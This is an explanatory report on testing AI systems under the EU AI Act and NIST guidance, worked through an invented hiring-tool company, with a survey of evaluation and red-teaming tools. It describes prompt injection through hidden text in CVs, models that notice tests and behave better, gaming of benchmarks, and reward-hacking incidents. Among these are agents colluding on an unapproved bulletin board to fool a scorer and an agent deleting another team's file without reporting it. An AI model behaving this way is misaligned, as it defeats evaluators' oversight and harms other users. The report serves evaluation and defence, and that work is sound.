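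NIST's draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people target it. If the company paid engineers bonuses for raising precision, they could raise it by shortlisting only the ten most obvious candidates. NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real use. Before relying on any result, Marks would ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions affected them, and what it did not test.

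### COMPL-AI's 18 requirements and 27 benchmarks

NIST's method leaves the choice of tests to the organisation, whereas COMPL-AI, a free software suite, comes with the tests already chosen. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published it in October 2024. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first technical interpretation of the AI Act and limits it to large language models.

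They began with the six ethical principles set out in the Act's introductory recitals, such as transparency and technical robustness. Under each principle they gathered the relevant articles and restated them in terms AI researchers already use. This gave 18 technical requirements, each tagged as applying to high-risk systems, to all general-purpose models or only to those with systemic risk. They then searched the research literature for benchmarks that fitted each requirement and ended up with 27.

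| Duty in the Act | Technical requirement | How COMPL-AI tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience to errors and faults (Article 15) | Robustness and predictability | Asks exam questions again with spelling errors, in dialect or in other words, among other checks |
| Resistance to manipulation (Article 15) | Cyberattack resilience | Tries hand-written prompts that hijack the model's task or extract its instructions |
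| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Disclosure of AI presence | Puts the model in 74 scenarios, some misleading, with yes-or-no questions about whether it is human |
| Output that the user can interpret (Article 13) | Interpretability | Compares how confident the model is with how often it is right |
| Machine-detectable output (Article 50) | Traceability | Looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text, and checks whether it survives paraphrasing |
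| No discriminatory impacts (fifth principle) | Fairness | Checks whether the model's guess at a person's income depends on their sex, and whether its recommendations change with protected characteristics |

The team ran up to 23 of the benchmarks on 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama, and converted every result to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. No model did well on everything. Fairness scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.63. On disclosure, Claude 3 Opus correctly denied being human every time, while Yi-34B did so in only 36% of the scenarios. Smaller models were less robust, with Mistral-7B scoring 0.53 compared with 0.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. Capability scores did not reliably predict the others. Qwen1.5-72B did fairly well on the capability benchmarks but had the lowest scores for fairness and interpretability.

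Some requirements produced no useful result. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate test for two of them:

- Explainability, because a language model's account of why it gave an answer is often unreliable, and nobody has a rigorous way to measure how good an explanation is.
- Corrigibility, because researchers have no agreed definition or benchmark for it, and because it depends heavily on the rest of the system.

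The testers could not assess the suitability of training data either, because developers had not released it. The privacy benchmark ran but gave every model a perfect score. It checks whether a model has memorised particular personal details, and without the training data the testers had to guess which details to look for. The copyright benchmark has the same weakness. It looks for a sample of well-known books, and no model scored below 0.98. Every model scored zero on traceability because none came with a watermark.

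These near-maximum scores inflate the overall scores, which are simple averages of the results under five principles. Mistral-7B scored only 0.40 for technical robustness and safety, but 0.72 overall. It scored 0.99 for privacy and data governance and 0.98 for social and environmental well-being, two areas where no model scored below 0.96. Without those two areas, its average would be 0.55, and its gap to GPT-4 Turbo would grow from 0.12 to 0.19.

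Guldimann and colleagues average the scores because the Act does not rank its requirements. But a provider has to meet every requirement that applies to it, and a good privacy score does not make up for a poor robustness score. The lowest score would therefore be a better summary of compliance than the average. The team warns that the suite is not official auditing software, and that nobody can use its scores to establish compliance until there are standards for interpreting them.

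The suite had apparently not grown by October 2026, when *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) still described it as 18 requirements and 27 benchmarks. The paper rated the suite the most closely grounded in regulation of the tools it compared. But the suite's published results are for models from 2024, and one of its main robustness tests rewrites questions from MMLU, the exam that leading models have since largely mastered.

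COMPL-AI predates the Code of Practice, and none of its 27 benchmarks measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. The invented company therefore could not use them to meet its main testing duty for the frontier model. The fairness and manipulation tests are a reasonable first screen for the language model inside the hiring tool.

### From a fixed suite to a menu

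COMPL-AI tests a language model on its own, but the high-risk rules apply to a whole system and to the organisation behind it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., December 2025) provides a broader mapping that sorts the high-risk duties into eleven groups. Seven follow the European Commission's earlier ethics guidelines, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper divides each group into smaller requirements and attaches checks taken from international standards, an auditors' manual and research papers.

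Every check is either a control, meaning a procedure or safeguard that should exist, or a test of how the system behaves. A second label shows whether it concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. Technical robustness and safety has seven checks, five of them tests. One is "chaos engineering", in which engineers break parts of a running system to see whether it recovers.

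Several of these tests only check whether someone else has tested. For the entry on red teaming, the assessor examines whether adversarial testing takes place, so an afternoon of it could satisfy the entry as easily as a month. The mapping is therefore more useful to an auditor planning a visit than to an engineer, who still has to find the test items, the metric and the pass mark.

The only test used for accuracy is calibration, which compares a system's stated confidence with how often it is right. If the hiring tool gives a group of applicants a 70% chance of being suitable, about 70% of them should turn out to be suitable. Calibration is useful to know, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Of the 1,000 applications in the test set, 100 come from suitable people, so a tool that gave every applicant a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't rank them.

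Buscemi's October 2026 paper covers a later stage, the regulatory sandbox, where a provider tests a system under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market. Each EU member state must have at least one sandbox by August 2027, and joining is voluntary. The Configurator is free software for running the technical tests there. Users pick checks from a catalogue, add their own tests, and store the results in a common format. It then produces different views and reports for engineers, lawyers and officials.

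A fixed suite like COMPL-AI makes models easy to compare but cannot meet a sector's specific needs. The Configurator lets a hospital and a recruitment firm each choose tests relevant to them, but this makes their results harder to compare. They could also choose easy tests, and the regulator would have to catch this. There is little evidence for the Configurator so far. One pilot used it to combine results and write reports, and contributed to a regulator's official exit report, the document that closes a sandbox project. By the team's own assessment, the pilot did not use the function that lets users tailor the tests.

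### Duties about process and judgment

Some duties concern how people use a system rather than a property of the model. For this reason, COMPL-AI derives no technical requirement from the Act's first principle, human agency and oversight. The December 2025 mapping lists seven checks for that principle, all of them controls, including one that confirms a person can take over from the system at any time.

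A recruiter who has an override button may never press it. The company could test whether recruiters use it by slipping 20 obviously bad rankings into a trial and counting how many they correct. If they correct only three, the override provides little oversight in practice. But the count would not show whether 15 corrections are enough, or whether the recruiters have enough time and authority to do the job properly in an ordinary week.

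The duty to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable is even harder to turn into a test. A test can estimate how many suitable applicants the tool will reject. But whether that number is acceptable depends on what employers would do without the tool and on who loses out, so people who agree on the estimate may still disagree about the risk. Guldimann and colleagues note that legal drafters deliberately leave room for judges to use their discretion. If a company interprets "appropriate" as 80%, a court may later decide differently.

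### Where a pass mark could come from

Article 15 sets no pass mark for accuracy, and neither COMPL-AI nor the December 2025 mapping provides one. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues write that metrics, thresholds and testing methods "cannot be prescribed in advance", because every system, sector and risk differs.

That is true of a rule meant to cover everything from exam grading to border control, but it is less convincing for one well-defined product. China's standard for public chatbots sets numerical pass marks, and a European regulator could do the same for software that ranks CVs. The pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but it would be the same for every supplier.

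Until somebody sets such a number, the company needs reasons for its own. It has at least three places to look:

- **The process that the tool replaces.** If recruiters working alone find 70 of the 100 suitable applicants, with a shortlist of the same length, a tool that finds 50 makes things worse. The pass mark should be at least 70%.
- **The cost of each kind of error.** A missed applicant may cost the employer little and the applicant a great deal, which argues for a higher mark on recall than on precision.
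- **Competing products.** If similar tools find 80 of the 100, a mark of 70% will be hard to defend.

The comparison with recruiters is the strongest starting point, because the company can measure it and an outsider can repeat it. But matching recruiters does not make the tool's results lawful. If recruiters overlook qualified older applicants, a tool that overlooks them equally often only meets a bad standard. A sandbox would let the company explain its reasoning to a regulator before launch, and the exit report could support a later audit.

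### When the same word means different things

Tables that match one framework to another often do so by keyword, but they can link the same term to different requirements. COMPL-AI uses calibration to measure interpretability, while the December 2025 mapping uses it to measure accuracy. A company that merged the two tables could run one calibration test and count it toward both requirements, without learning whether a hiring tool finds good applicants or whether recruiters understand its rankings.

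"Robustness" also means different things in different tests. In COMPL-AI, it mostly means giving consistent answers when the wording changes. ARIA measured "contextual robustness", which NIST defines as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including different real-world settings and users' expectations. The hiring tool could handle every spelling mistake in the test set and still fall short of the expectations of hospital recruiters, who read CVs differently from law firm recruiters. NIST says that each characteristic of trustworthy AI needs its own portfolio of measurements, and that context is crucial.

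COMPL-AI's corrigibility requirement seems to rest on a mismatch between two meanings of "corrigible". The requirement comes from Article 7 of the EU AI Act, which lists the factors the European Commission considers when it adds new uses to the high-risk category. One factor is whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". For a hiring tool, that would mean whether a rejected applicant can be reconsidered. In AI research, corrigibility usually means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Because Article 7 sets out factors for the Commission to consider, the requirement that COMPL-AI could not test may not be a duty on providers.

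Searching for tests by name can mislead in the same way. NIST's *AI Metrics and Measurement Methods*, a public catalogue, lists a metric called "adversariality" for evaluating adversarial robustness. It is the percentage of randomly sampled viewpoints from which a system assigns an object to the attacker's chosen class, which suits an image classifier but not a system that handles CVs. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, by Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), contains 339 invented scenarios that measure how well software can classify a system's risk level, find the relevant articles and list the obligations. A program that scores well might be a useful legal assistant, but its score doesn't show whether the program itself complies with the Act.

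The remedy is to match tests to duties at the third step, the definition, because that is where differences between frameworks become visible. If two frameworks define a property the same way, one test can serve both.

### Whether a partial test is worth running

Defenders of partial tests argue that a benchmark can catch a failure without capturing a whole legal duty. Yi-34B failed to deny being human in 64% of COMPL-AI's scenarios, which is clearly a problem even without an agreed pass mark. The zeros for traceability were also informative, since they showed that none of the 12 models came with a built-in watermark.

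The reply is right about bad scores, except that a bad score for a model does not always mean the product breaches the Act. A company could build a chatbot on Yi-34B and show users a notice that they are talking to AI, which may be enough to comply. The company would still learn from the score that it needs the notice.

Good scores deserve much less trust than bad ones. All 12 models got full marks for privacy on a test that could hardly have detected a privacy problem in any of them, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that result and still mislead customers. The invented company should therefore block a release that fails a partial test, but never approve one only because it passes. If the hiring tool drops a quarter of its shortlist over formatting, the engineers have something to fix, but if it drops nobody, they should try a harder set of CVs before telling a customer that the tool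 is robust.

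## Choosing among industry and government testing tools

Once the hypothetical company has defined its tests, it needs software to run them, and someone may have already written some of the tests. The best-known tools do five different jobs.

| Job | Tools | Who maintains them |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests, score the answers and keep records (evaluation harness) | Inspect | UK AISI |
| | Moonshot | The AI Verify Foundation, Singapore |
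| Attack a system to find its weaknesses (scanner or red-teaming kit) | garak | NVIDIA |
| | PyRIT | Microsoft |
| | Dioptra | NIST |
| Hold long simulated conversations to see how a model behaves (behaviour auditor) | Petri and Bloom | Meridian Labs, a nonprofit; both tools came from Anthropic |
| Compare models on the same harmful requests (shared benchmark) | AILuminate | MLCommons, an industry consortium |
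| Test models on data their developers have never seen (hidden test set) | AITE | NIST |

The harnesses, attack tools and auditors are free software that a company can run itself. For AILuminate and AITE, an outside body runs the official test.

### Evaluation harnesses

Inspect builds every test from three parts, which UK AISI's *Inspect* calls datasets, solvers and scorers. A dataset is a table of inputs, each with a target answer or instructions for grading. A solver gets a response from the system, and a scorer judges it. The company's test with 1,000 pairs of CVs would run like this:

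1. Each row of the dataset holds one pair of CVs.
2. The solver gives the hiring tool the first CV along with 99 other applications and notes its rank. It then swaps in the second CV and repeats the ranking.
3. The scorer marks whether the two ranks differ.
4. Inspect adds up the results and saves a log. An engineer can open row 412 and see exactly what happened to that pair.

The engineers would have to write this solver themselves. The simplest ready-made one sends a prompt to a language model and collects the reply, so it would test the model inside the hiring tool but not the rest of the product. But once they have written the test, they can rerun it on another company's model by changing one setting, which helps their company decide whether to switch.

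UK AISI released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Inspect is still in development, and UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, released on 20 May 2026, carries a "beta" label. A second team trying to repeat a test would therefore need to know which version of Inspect was used.

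A serious test needs more than a harness. The Engineering Playbook also covers isolating dangerous tests, auditing calls to outside models and finding enough computing power. The CV test needs little of this, but the test in which the frontier model attacks a practice hospital network needs strong isolation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the July incident that ended with OpenAI agents attacking Hugging Face. In that incident, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

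Moonshot does much the same job as Inspect but is easier to use. Its basic unit is a "recipe", which combines a dataset, a prompt template and a metric. A "cookbook" groups several recipes. Users can pick a cookbook from a web page, run it on a chosen model and get a report. They can also attack several models side by side by sending them all the same prompt. A small firm comparing three chatbots before buying one may prefer Moonshot for that reason.

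The foundation behind Moonshot also maintains AI Verify, an older Singaporean toolkit that combines software tests with checks on how an organisation manages its AI. Its original tests suit conventional prediction software better than chatbots. Buscemi and colleagues consider AI Verify the existing tool closest in purpose to their own software for regulatory sandboxes, but they found no documented way to combine its results with those of any given outside tool. AI Verify might suit the hiring tool well if it calculated scores from a table of qualifications and years of experience, but the hiring tool uses a language model to process CVs, so Inspect is the better choice.

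### Scanners and red-teaming kits

garak works like the scanners that security teams use to check a computer network for known holes. The user points it at a model and chooses a set of "probes", each of which sends prepared hostile inputs of one type. "Detectors" then examine the replies for signs of failure, such as leaked private instructions, and garak reports how often each type of attack worked. A company can run the same scan after every change to its model. A clean report means that the model resisted the attacks in the collection, which may not include the one that somebody invents next month.

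PyRIT is more of a toolkit for human red teams. The tester sets an objective and chooses the system to attack. The software can reword a request, send it, score the reply and use another model to decide what to try next, over many turns. Microsoft's red team built it and released it in February 2024. It suits attacks on a particular product, such as hiding instructions to the hiring tool in a CV, because the tester can tailor the objective and the attack to that product.

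NIST built Dioptra, a platform for controlled experiments, to support the Measure function of its risk framework. Users choose a model, an attack and sometimes a defence, then measure how much the model's performance drops as the attack gets stronger. Many of its early examples involve image classifiers, so it would be more useful to a firm whose software reads passport photos than to the hypothetical company.

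Scanners and red-teaming kits usually report an attack success rate, the share of hostile inputs that made the system misbehave. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that this rate can vary between sessions, so a tester should average several runs. They also warn against comparing different applications by this rate alone. A banking chatbot, for example, needs attacks about banking. They also describe JailBench, a Chinese benchmark that exposed weaknesses that English-centred datasets had missed. The invented company sells across the European Union, so an English-only scan would leave most of its customers' languages untested.

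The detector can also distort the rate. If 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a detector that catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the 980 safe replies will report about 38 successes. The reported rate is then 3.8% when the true rate is 2%, and about half the reported successes are false alarms. People need to read a sample of both flagged and unflagged replies before anyone uses the rate to block a release.

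### Automated behaviour auditors

Some failures appear only in long conversations. A model might refuse to mislead a customer at first, then give in after ten messages of pressure from its operator. Petri tests for this kind of behaviour using three models in separate roles, as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains. A person writes a "seed", a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation with the target model, simulates any tools the target tries to use, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript against a fixed set of criteria.

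To test for the harmful manipulation that the EU's Code of Practice covers, a seed might describe an elderly customer who wants to cancel a subscription and an operator who has told the model to keep every customer. The judge would score whether the model lied about the cancellation terms or exploited the customer's fears.

Petri comes with more than 170 test scenarios, called seeds. Bloom, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists as a December 2025 release, uses a model to write scenarios from the user's description of a behaviour such as flattery. The model also produces a scale from 1 to 10 for judging them, and Petri then runs the conversations. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* recommends Petri for specific scenarios and Bloom for exploring one kind of behaviour in depth.

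Both tools have trouble with models that notice the test, because a model that recognises an artificial situation may behave better than it would with real customers. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies, more realistic seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together they produced a median cut of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test. Anthropic tuned the remedies against cases where the model said outright that it was being tested, and it had no firm evidence on how much they reduced unspoken awareness. The remedies also made the temptations so subtle that some models missed them, which could make a model look better behaved than it was.

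Anthropic cautions that Petri's scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many of the seed instructions could provoke the behaviour being scored. Adding 50 seeds about flattery could raise a model's average flattery score without any change in the model. A fixed pass mark such as "a deception score below 0.05" is therefore unsuitable. A company using Petri could instead require a new model to score no worse than its current one on the same seeds, with the same auditor and judge.

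### Shared benchmarks and hidden test sets

MLCommons released version 1.0 of AILuminate in December 2024 to give companies a common way to compare how chatbots respond to harmful requests. The benchmark has 24,000 prompts in twelve categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. Half are available for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official test. The benchmark uses several models in combination to judge whether each answer is acceptable.

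The result is one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. An Excellent model gives unacceptable answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, or fewer than 12 out of 12,000. The other grades are relative to reference models. A Good model gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as the reference, so "Good" means roughly average for the comparison group, though a customer may well read it as a safety verdict.

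AILuminate measures how a model answers a direct request, not whether the model has the knowledge to help build a weapon or whether a patient attacker could extract that knowledge. The company could use the grade to answer a customer's question about harmful content, but would need other tests for the catastrophic risks that the state laws cover.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) hides all its test data from developers, so they can't train their models on it, whether deliberately or by accident. NIST (2026) set out the rules on 24 July. Organisations submit an original dataset that others can't access, along with a task for models to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the data. NIST then publishes each model's name, scores and margin of uncertainty.

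The programme is still very small. It launched with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to reach hundreds of tests over four phases, which have no fixed dates. The first three tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). None of them would help the company with either product. In a later phase, an association of employers could submit a set of invented CVs so that every supplier's model would take the same hidden test.

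Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but makes its mistakes harder to find. If 30 of a test's 1,000 pairs of CVs contained an error, outsiders could spot the errors in a public dataset, but finding them in a secret one would take a trusted reviewer. Publishing some practice items, as MLCommons does, at least shows outsiders what kind of questions the test contains.

### How tools move between governments and companies

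Organisations outside government also use Inspect, the British government's testing framework. UK AISI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and the standard commands for Bloom, a testing tool that began at Anthropic, also run through it.

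Government testers have also adopted company-built tools. According to Anthropic, UK AISI used a pre-release version of Petri and later made the tool a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. UK AISI's red team now helps Meridian Labs develop Petri.

Governments also use public benchmarks and testing platforms. NIST looked for cheating in past agent tests, including some from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI helped check and release. In some tests, agents had found solutions using information they wouldn't have had in the real situation. In spring 2025, UK AISI used Gray Swan, a private security company, to run a public contest with more attackers than a government institute could easily hire. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants competing for $171,800 in prizes made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 anonymous models and succeeded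 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time.

Sharing testing tools saves money and makes results easier to compare, but a developer and the government tester checking its work may then rely on the same code. If a harness wrongly stopped long tasks after ten minutes, both would underestimate the model's abilities, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A regulator that wants an independent check should repeat at least a few important tests with different software, or have people review the transcripts.

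### Whether regulators endorse any of them

The EU AI Act, the three American frontier laws and China's chatbot standard don't name any of these tools.

Official sources mention some tools. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the government-backed International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, names Inspect and Moonshot as examples of software with many benchmarks already installed, but does not tell anyone to use them. The OECD's *Inspect* is an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. In 2024 a European Commission spokesman welcomed COMPL-AI, the suite of tests based on the AI Act, as a first step in turning the law into technical requirements. His comment was more favourable than a catalogue entry, but it had no legal effect.

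NIST states in its AITE overview that naming a commercial product doesn't mean NIST recommends it or considers it the best available. UK AISI thinks well of Inspect, but it's a research institute with no power to approve a company's compliance.

If a salesperson tells the company that a tool is "approved under the AI Act", the company should ask for the article or decision that approves it. Inspect is neither a harmonised standard nor one of the Commission's common specifications, so using it gives no presumption of conformity.

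Requiring one tool would end the confusion and let small companies know what to buy. But every developer would also know which test to prepare for, and a flaw in the tool would affect the whole market. A regulator could get most of the benefit by requiring a common format for results, including the tool's version and settings, and leaving the choice of software open.

### What a regulator can learn from the Frontier Hazard Tracker

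On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, whose questions the company keeps private. The most attention has gone to the benchmark for reward hacking, which Gray Swan calls cheating and which means satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated.

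OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Faisal describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

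A regulator could reasonably conclude that these models behave very differently in Gray Swan's scenarios, because the gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be chance. The results also show that low rates are technically possible, so a developer whose model cheats in half its runs can't argue that nobody knows how to do better. The EU AI Office could use such a result to justify asking that developer what its own tests found.

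Small differences are much less informative. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its score of 4.1% may not differ meaningfully from Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A model would score 4% if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. In the first case, the developer might have only one fault to fix. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which would help a regulator tell the two cases apart.

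The regulator couldn't infer how often a model cheats in ordinary use, because customers don't choose their tasks from Gray Swan's list. It also couldn't compare the rates directly with those of UK AISI, which counts a model as cheating when it exceeds a test's permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. UK AISI detects this with an automated monitor and treats its figures as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers human inspection and AI judges potentially unreliable, and instead plants known shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. Anyone comparing two cheating rates should first check how each tester defined and detected cheating.

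How often an agent cheats when it works alone may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A regulator assessing a product that uses dozens of agents would need a test with a similar number.

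A good cheating score is also weak evidence of safety against other hazards. The tracker measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on this test, with a 2.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures depend on the number of attempts, as pass@5 scores do. If the attacks were independent, a 17% success rate per attack would be enough to produce the 94% figure, and a supplier could truthfully quote the lower one.

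This benchmark is more useful than the one on cheating for the invented company's hiring tool, because a CV with hidden white text is an indirect prompt injection. The company would still have to test its own product, because the product's filters and instructions may make it more or less resistant to these attacks than the model alone.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, and OpenAI's models took the first four places on the cheating benchmark. None of this shows that the results are biased, and Nvidia scored poorly despite the partnership. But a regulator should know about these ties, and it should ask to see the private scenarios and rerun some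 of them before relying on the ranking in a formal decision.

### Whether to trust tools that AI companies build

Companies that build frontier models have much of the expertise needed to test them. Anthropic's staff see early versions of new models and learn which odd behaviours to look for. These companies also develop tools quickly. Petri reached its third major version within about a year of its release, while AITE began with three image tests. A public body could not easily have built Petri in that time. UK AISI adopted it, which suggests that the government's testers found it useful.

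Open code removes some reasons for suspicion. Anyone can read Petri's seeds, replace the judge, or run the whole test on a Claude model and publish an unflattering result. Anthropic also gave the project to Meridian Labs so that others would see Petri's results as neutral. Anthropic no longer controls future changes, but its earlier choices about which situations to test remain. Meridian Labs also has close ties to other parts of the field, since its founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect.

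A developer's choice of test situations matters more than any hidden trick in the code. The developer can write dozens of seeds about failures it has already fixed and none about those it hasn't noticed. A rival, consumer group or trade union might choose different situations, so the company should add seeds from people outside its engineering team, including recruiters and rejected applicants.

Blind spots shared by the judge and target models are harder to fix. If both classify a pushy sales pitch as enthusiasm, the judge will give the target's pitch a low manipulation score. In the Petri 2.0 results, Claude Opus 4.5 was both one of the two best-scoring models and one of the three judges. Anthropic reduced the problem of a model judging itself by adding judges from Google and OpenAI. But three models trained on much of the same public text may make the same mistake, and averaging their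 scores won't reveal it. The best available remedy is to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, as the International Network's guide recommends.

Developers can also train their models to pass the tests, even without meaning to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes how hard it is to tell whether training has taught a model to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. If engineers kept adjusting a model until its Petri scores improved, the scores would become a less reliable measure of its behavior, as Goodhart's law predicts. Testing with new seeds that the training team hasn't seen would help.

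On balance, these tools are good enough for finding problems, and rejecting them because a developer wrote them would mean missing real failures. They provide much weaker evidence that a developer's own model is safe. A regulator should give more weight to a result when someone outside the developer chose the situations, ran the test and checked a sample of the scores by hand, whoever wrote the software.

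### Choosing tools for the invented company

The company can compare tools by asking the same questions of each:

- Does it measure the property that the company defined, or only something with the same name?
- Can it test the finished product, or only the language model inside?
- Can people check its scoring, and does it keep a record of every answer?
- Where does the data go? Past job applications contain personal details, and a scorer that uses an outside model may send those details to another company.
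- Can it keep a dangerous test isolated?
- Who maintains it, and does that organisation have an interest in the result?

The first question eliminates the most tools. A benchmark may also be too easy to distinguish between strong models, so the International Network's guide advises evaluators of frontier models to check its difficulty before choosing it. The company should read some of the benchmark's questions itself, because a description like "measures fairness" could apply to many different tests.

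| What the company needs to test | Tool | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an applicant's name changes the ranking | Inspect | Write a solver that calls the whole hiring tool |
| Whether hidden text in a CV can fool the tool | garak for routine scans of the model, PyRIT for attacks on the product | Write attacks that suit CVs, in every language it sells in |
| Whether the frontier model can break into a hospital network | Inspect | Build the practice network and cut it off from real ones |
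| Whether the frontier model manipulates people | Bloom for a broad search, Petri for particular situations | Use judges from several companies and have people check a sample |
| Whether the frontier model helps with chemical or biological weapons | None of these is enough | Commission specialist tests, possibly with human volunteers |
| How the frontier model answers common harmful requests | AILuminate | Explain to customers what the grade leaves out |

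It has no need for Moonshot, which would duplicate Inspect, or for Dioptra. It can reconsider AITE when NIST adds tests involving text.

The weapons row would be the most expensive. AILuminate includes prompts about such weapons, and the tracker measures how well a model's safeguards resist requests for help with chemical and biological ones. Neither measures how much the model could help a determined novice once those safeguards fail. The company might use DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, for part of this, but it would still need people with relevant scientific training to interpret the result.

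The hiring tool is the easier place to start. Two engineers could probably build the CV test in Inspect within a few weeks, using invented CVs so that no personal data leaves the company. They should keep the CVs and the scoring rule in ordinary files, separate from the Inspect code, so that the company can move the test without rewriting it if UK AISI stops maintaining Inspect or a customer insists on another harness.

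## Running a test whose result can be relied on

A harness such as Inspect runs any test its users give it, even a bad one. NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models and agents, is the closest thing to an official manual for running tests well. NIST announced the draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. By early December NIST had not listed a final version, so citations should give the draft's date.

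In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a guide that builds on NIST's draft. It is meant for outside evaluators, but the invented company's engineers can use it too. Both documents mainly cover tests that software grades. Studies with human volunteers need other methods. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on SP 2400-801, its November draft about such studies.

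### The three stages of NIST AI 800-2

NIST divides an evaluation into three stages:

1. Set the objective and select benchmarks that serve it.
2. Design the procedure, write the code, run the test and debug it.
3. Analyse the results and report them.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says that an objective should state the ability being tested and how the result will be used. For the test in which the frontier model attacks a practice hospital network, the company might write: "We are measuring whether the model, working alone, can take over this network. If it succeeds in at least half of its attempts, we will apply the third-tier safeguards." The International Network also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the report before the testers start work on the model.

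Smith reports that automated benchmarks work best when tasks have a clear structure, have verifiable answers and change little over time. The test with 1,000 pairs of CVs fits that description. A benchmark won't measure whether recruiters trust the tool's rankings too much, because that depends on how people behave.

In the second stage, the company has to choose between testing every model the same way and adapting the test to get the best performance from each. The Network recommends scoring all models the same way and choosing the rest of the setup to suit the test's purpose. To compare two models for its hiring tool, the company should use the prompt that the product uses. To find out whether a model could take over a hospital's computer network, it should use whatever prompt works best for that model, because an attacker would do the same.

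Good testing is expensive, and the Network admits it has not settled which practices a small team should prioritize. The French member institute suggests starting with a cheap test and asking which results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If the model takes over the practice network in 19 of its first 20 attempts, the company can apply the safeguards without running another 80.

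### Bringing out the model's full ability

To bring out a model's full ability, engineers reword the instructions, change the format, raise the reasoning effort (the amount of thinking the model does before it answers) and record the effect of each change. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, since a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked that time.

The Network says that adjusting prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score is among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. Suppose engineers try 30 prompts on 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 40% with every prompt. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 50% by luck alone, and reporting that score would overstate the model's ability.

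To avoid this, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. With 400 short hacking tasks, the company could divide them like this:

- 4 tasks for exploring by hand how the model behaves
- 296 tasks for tuning the prompts and settings
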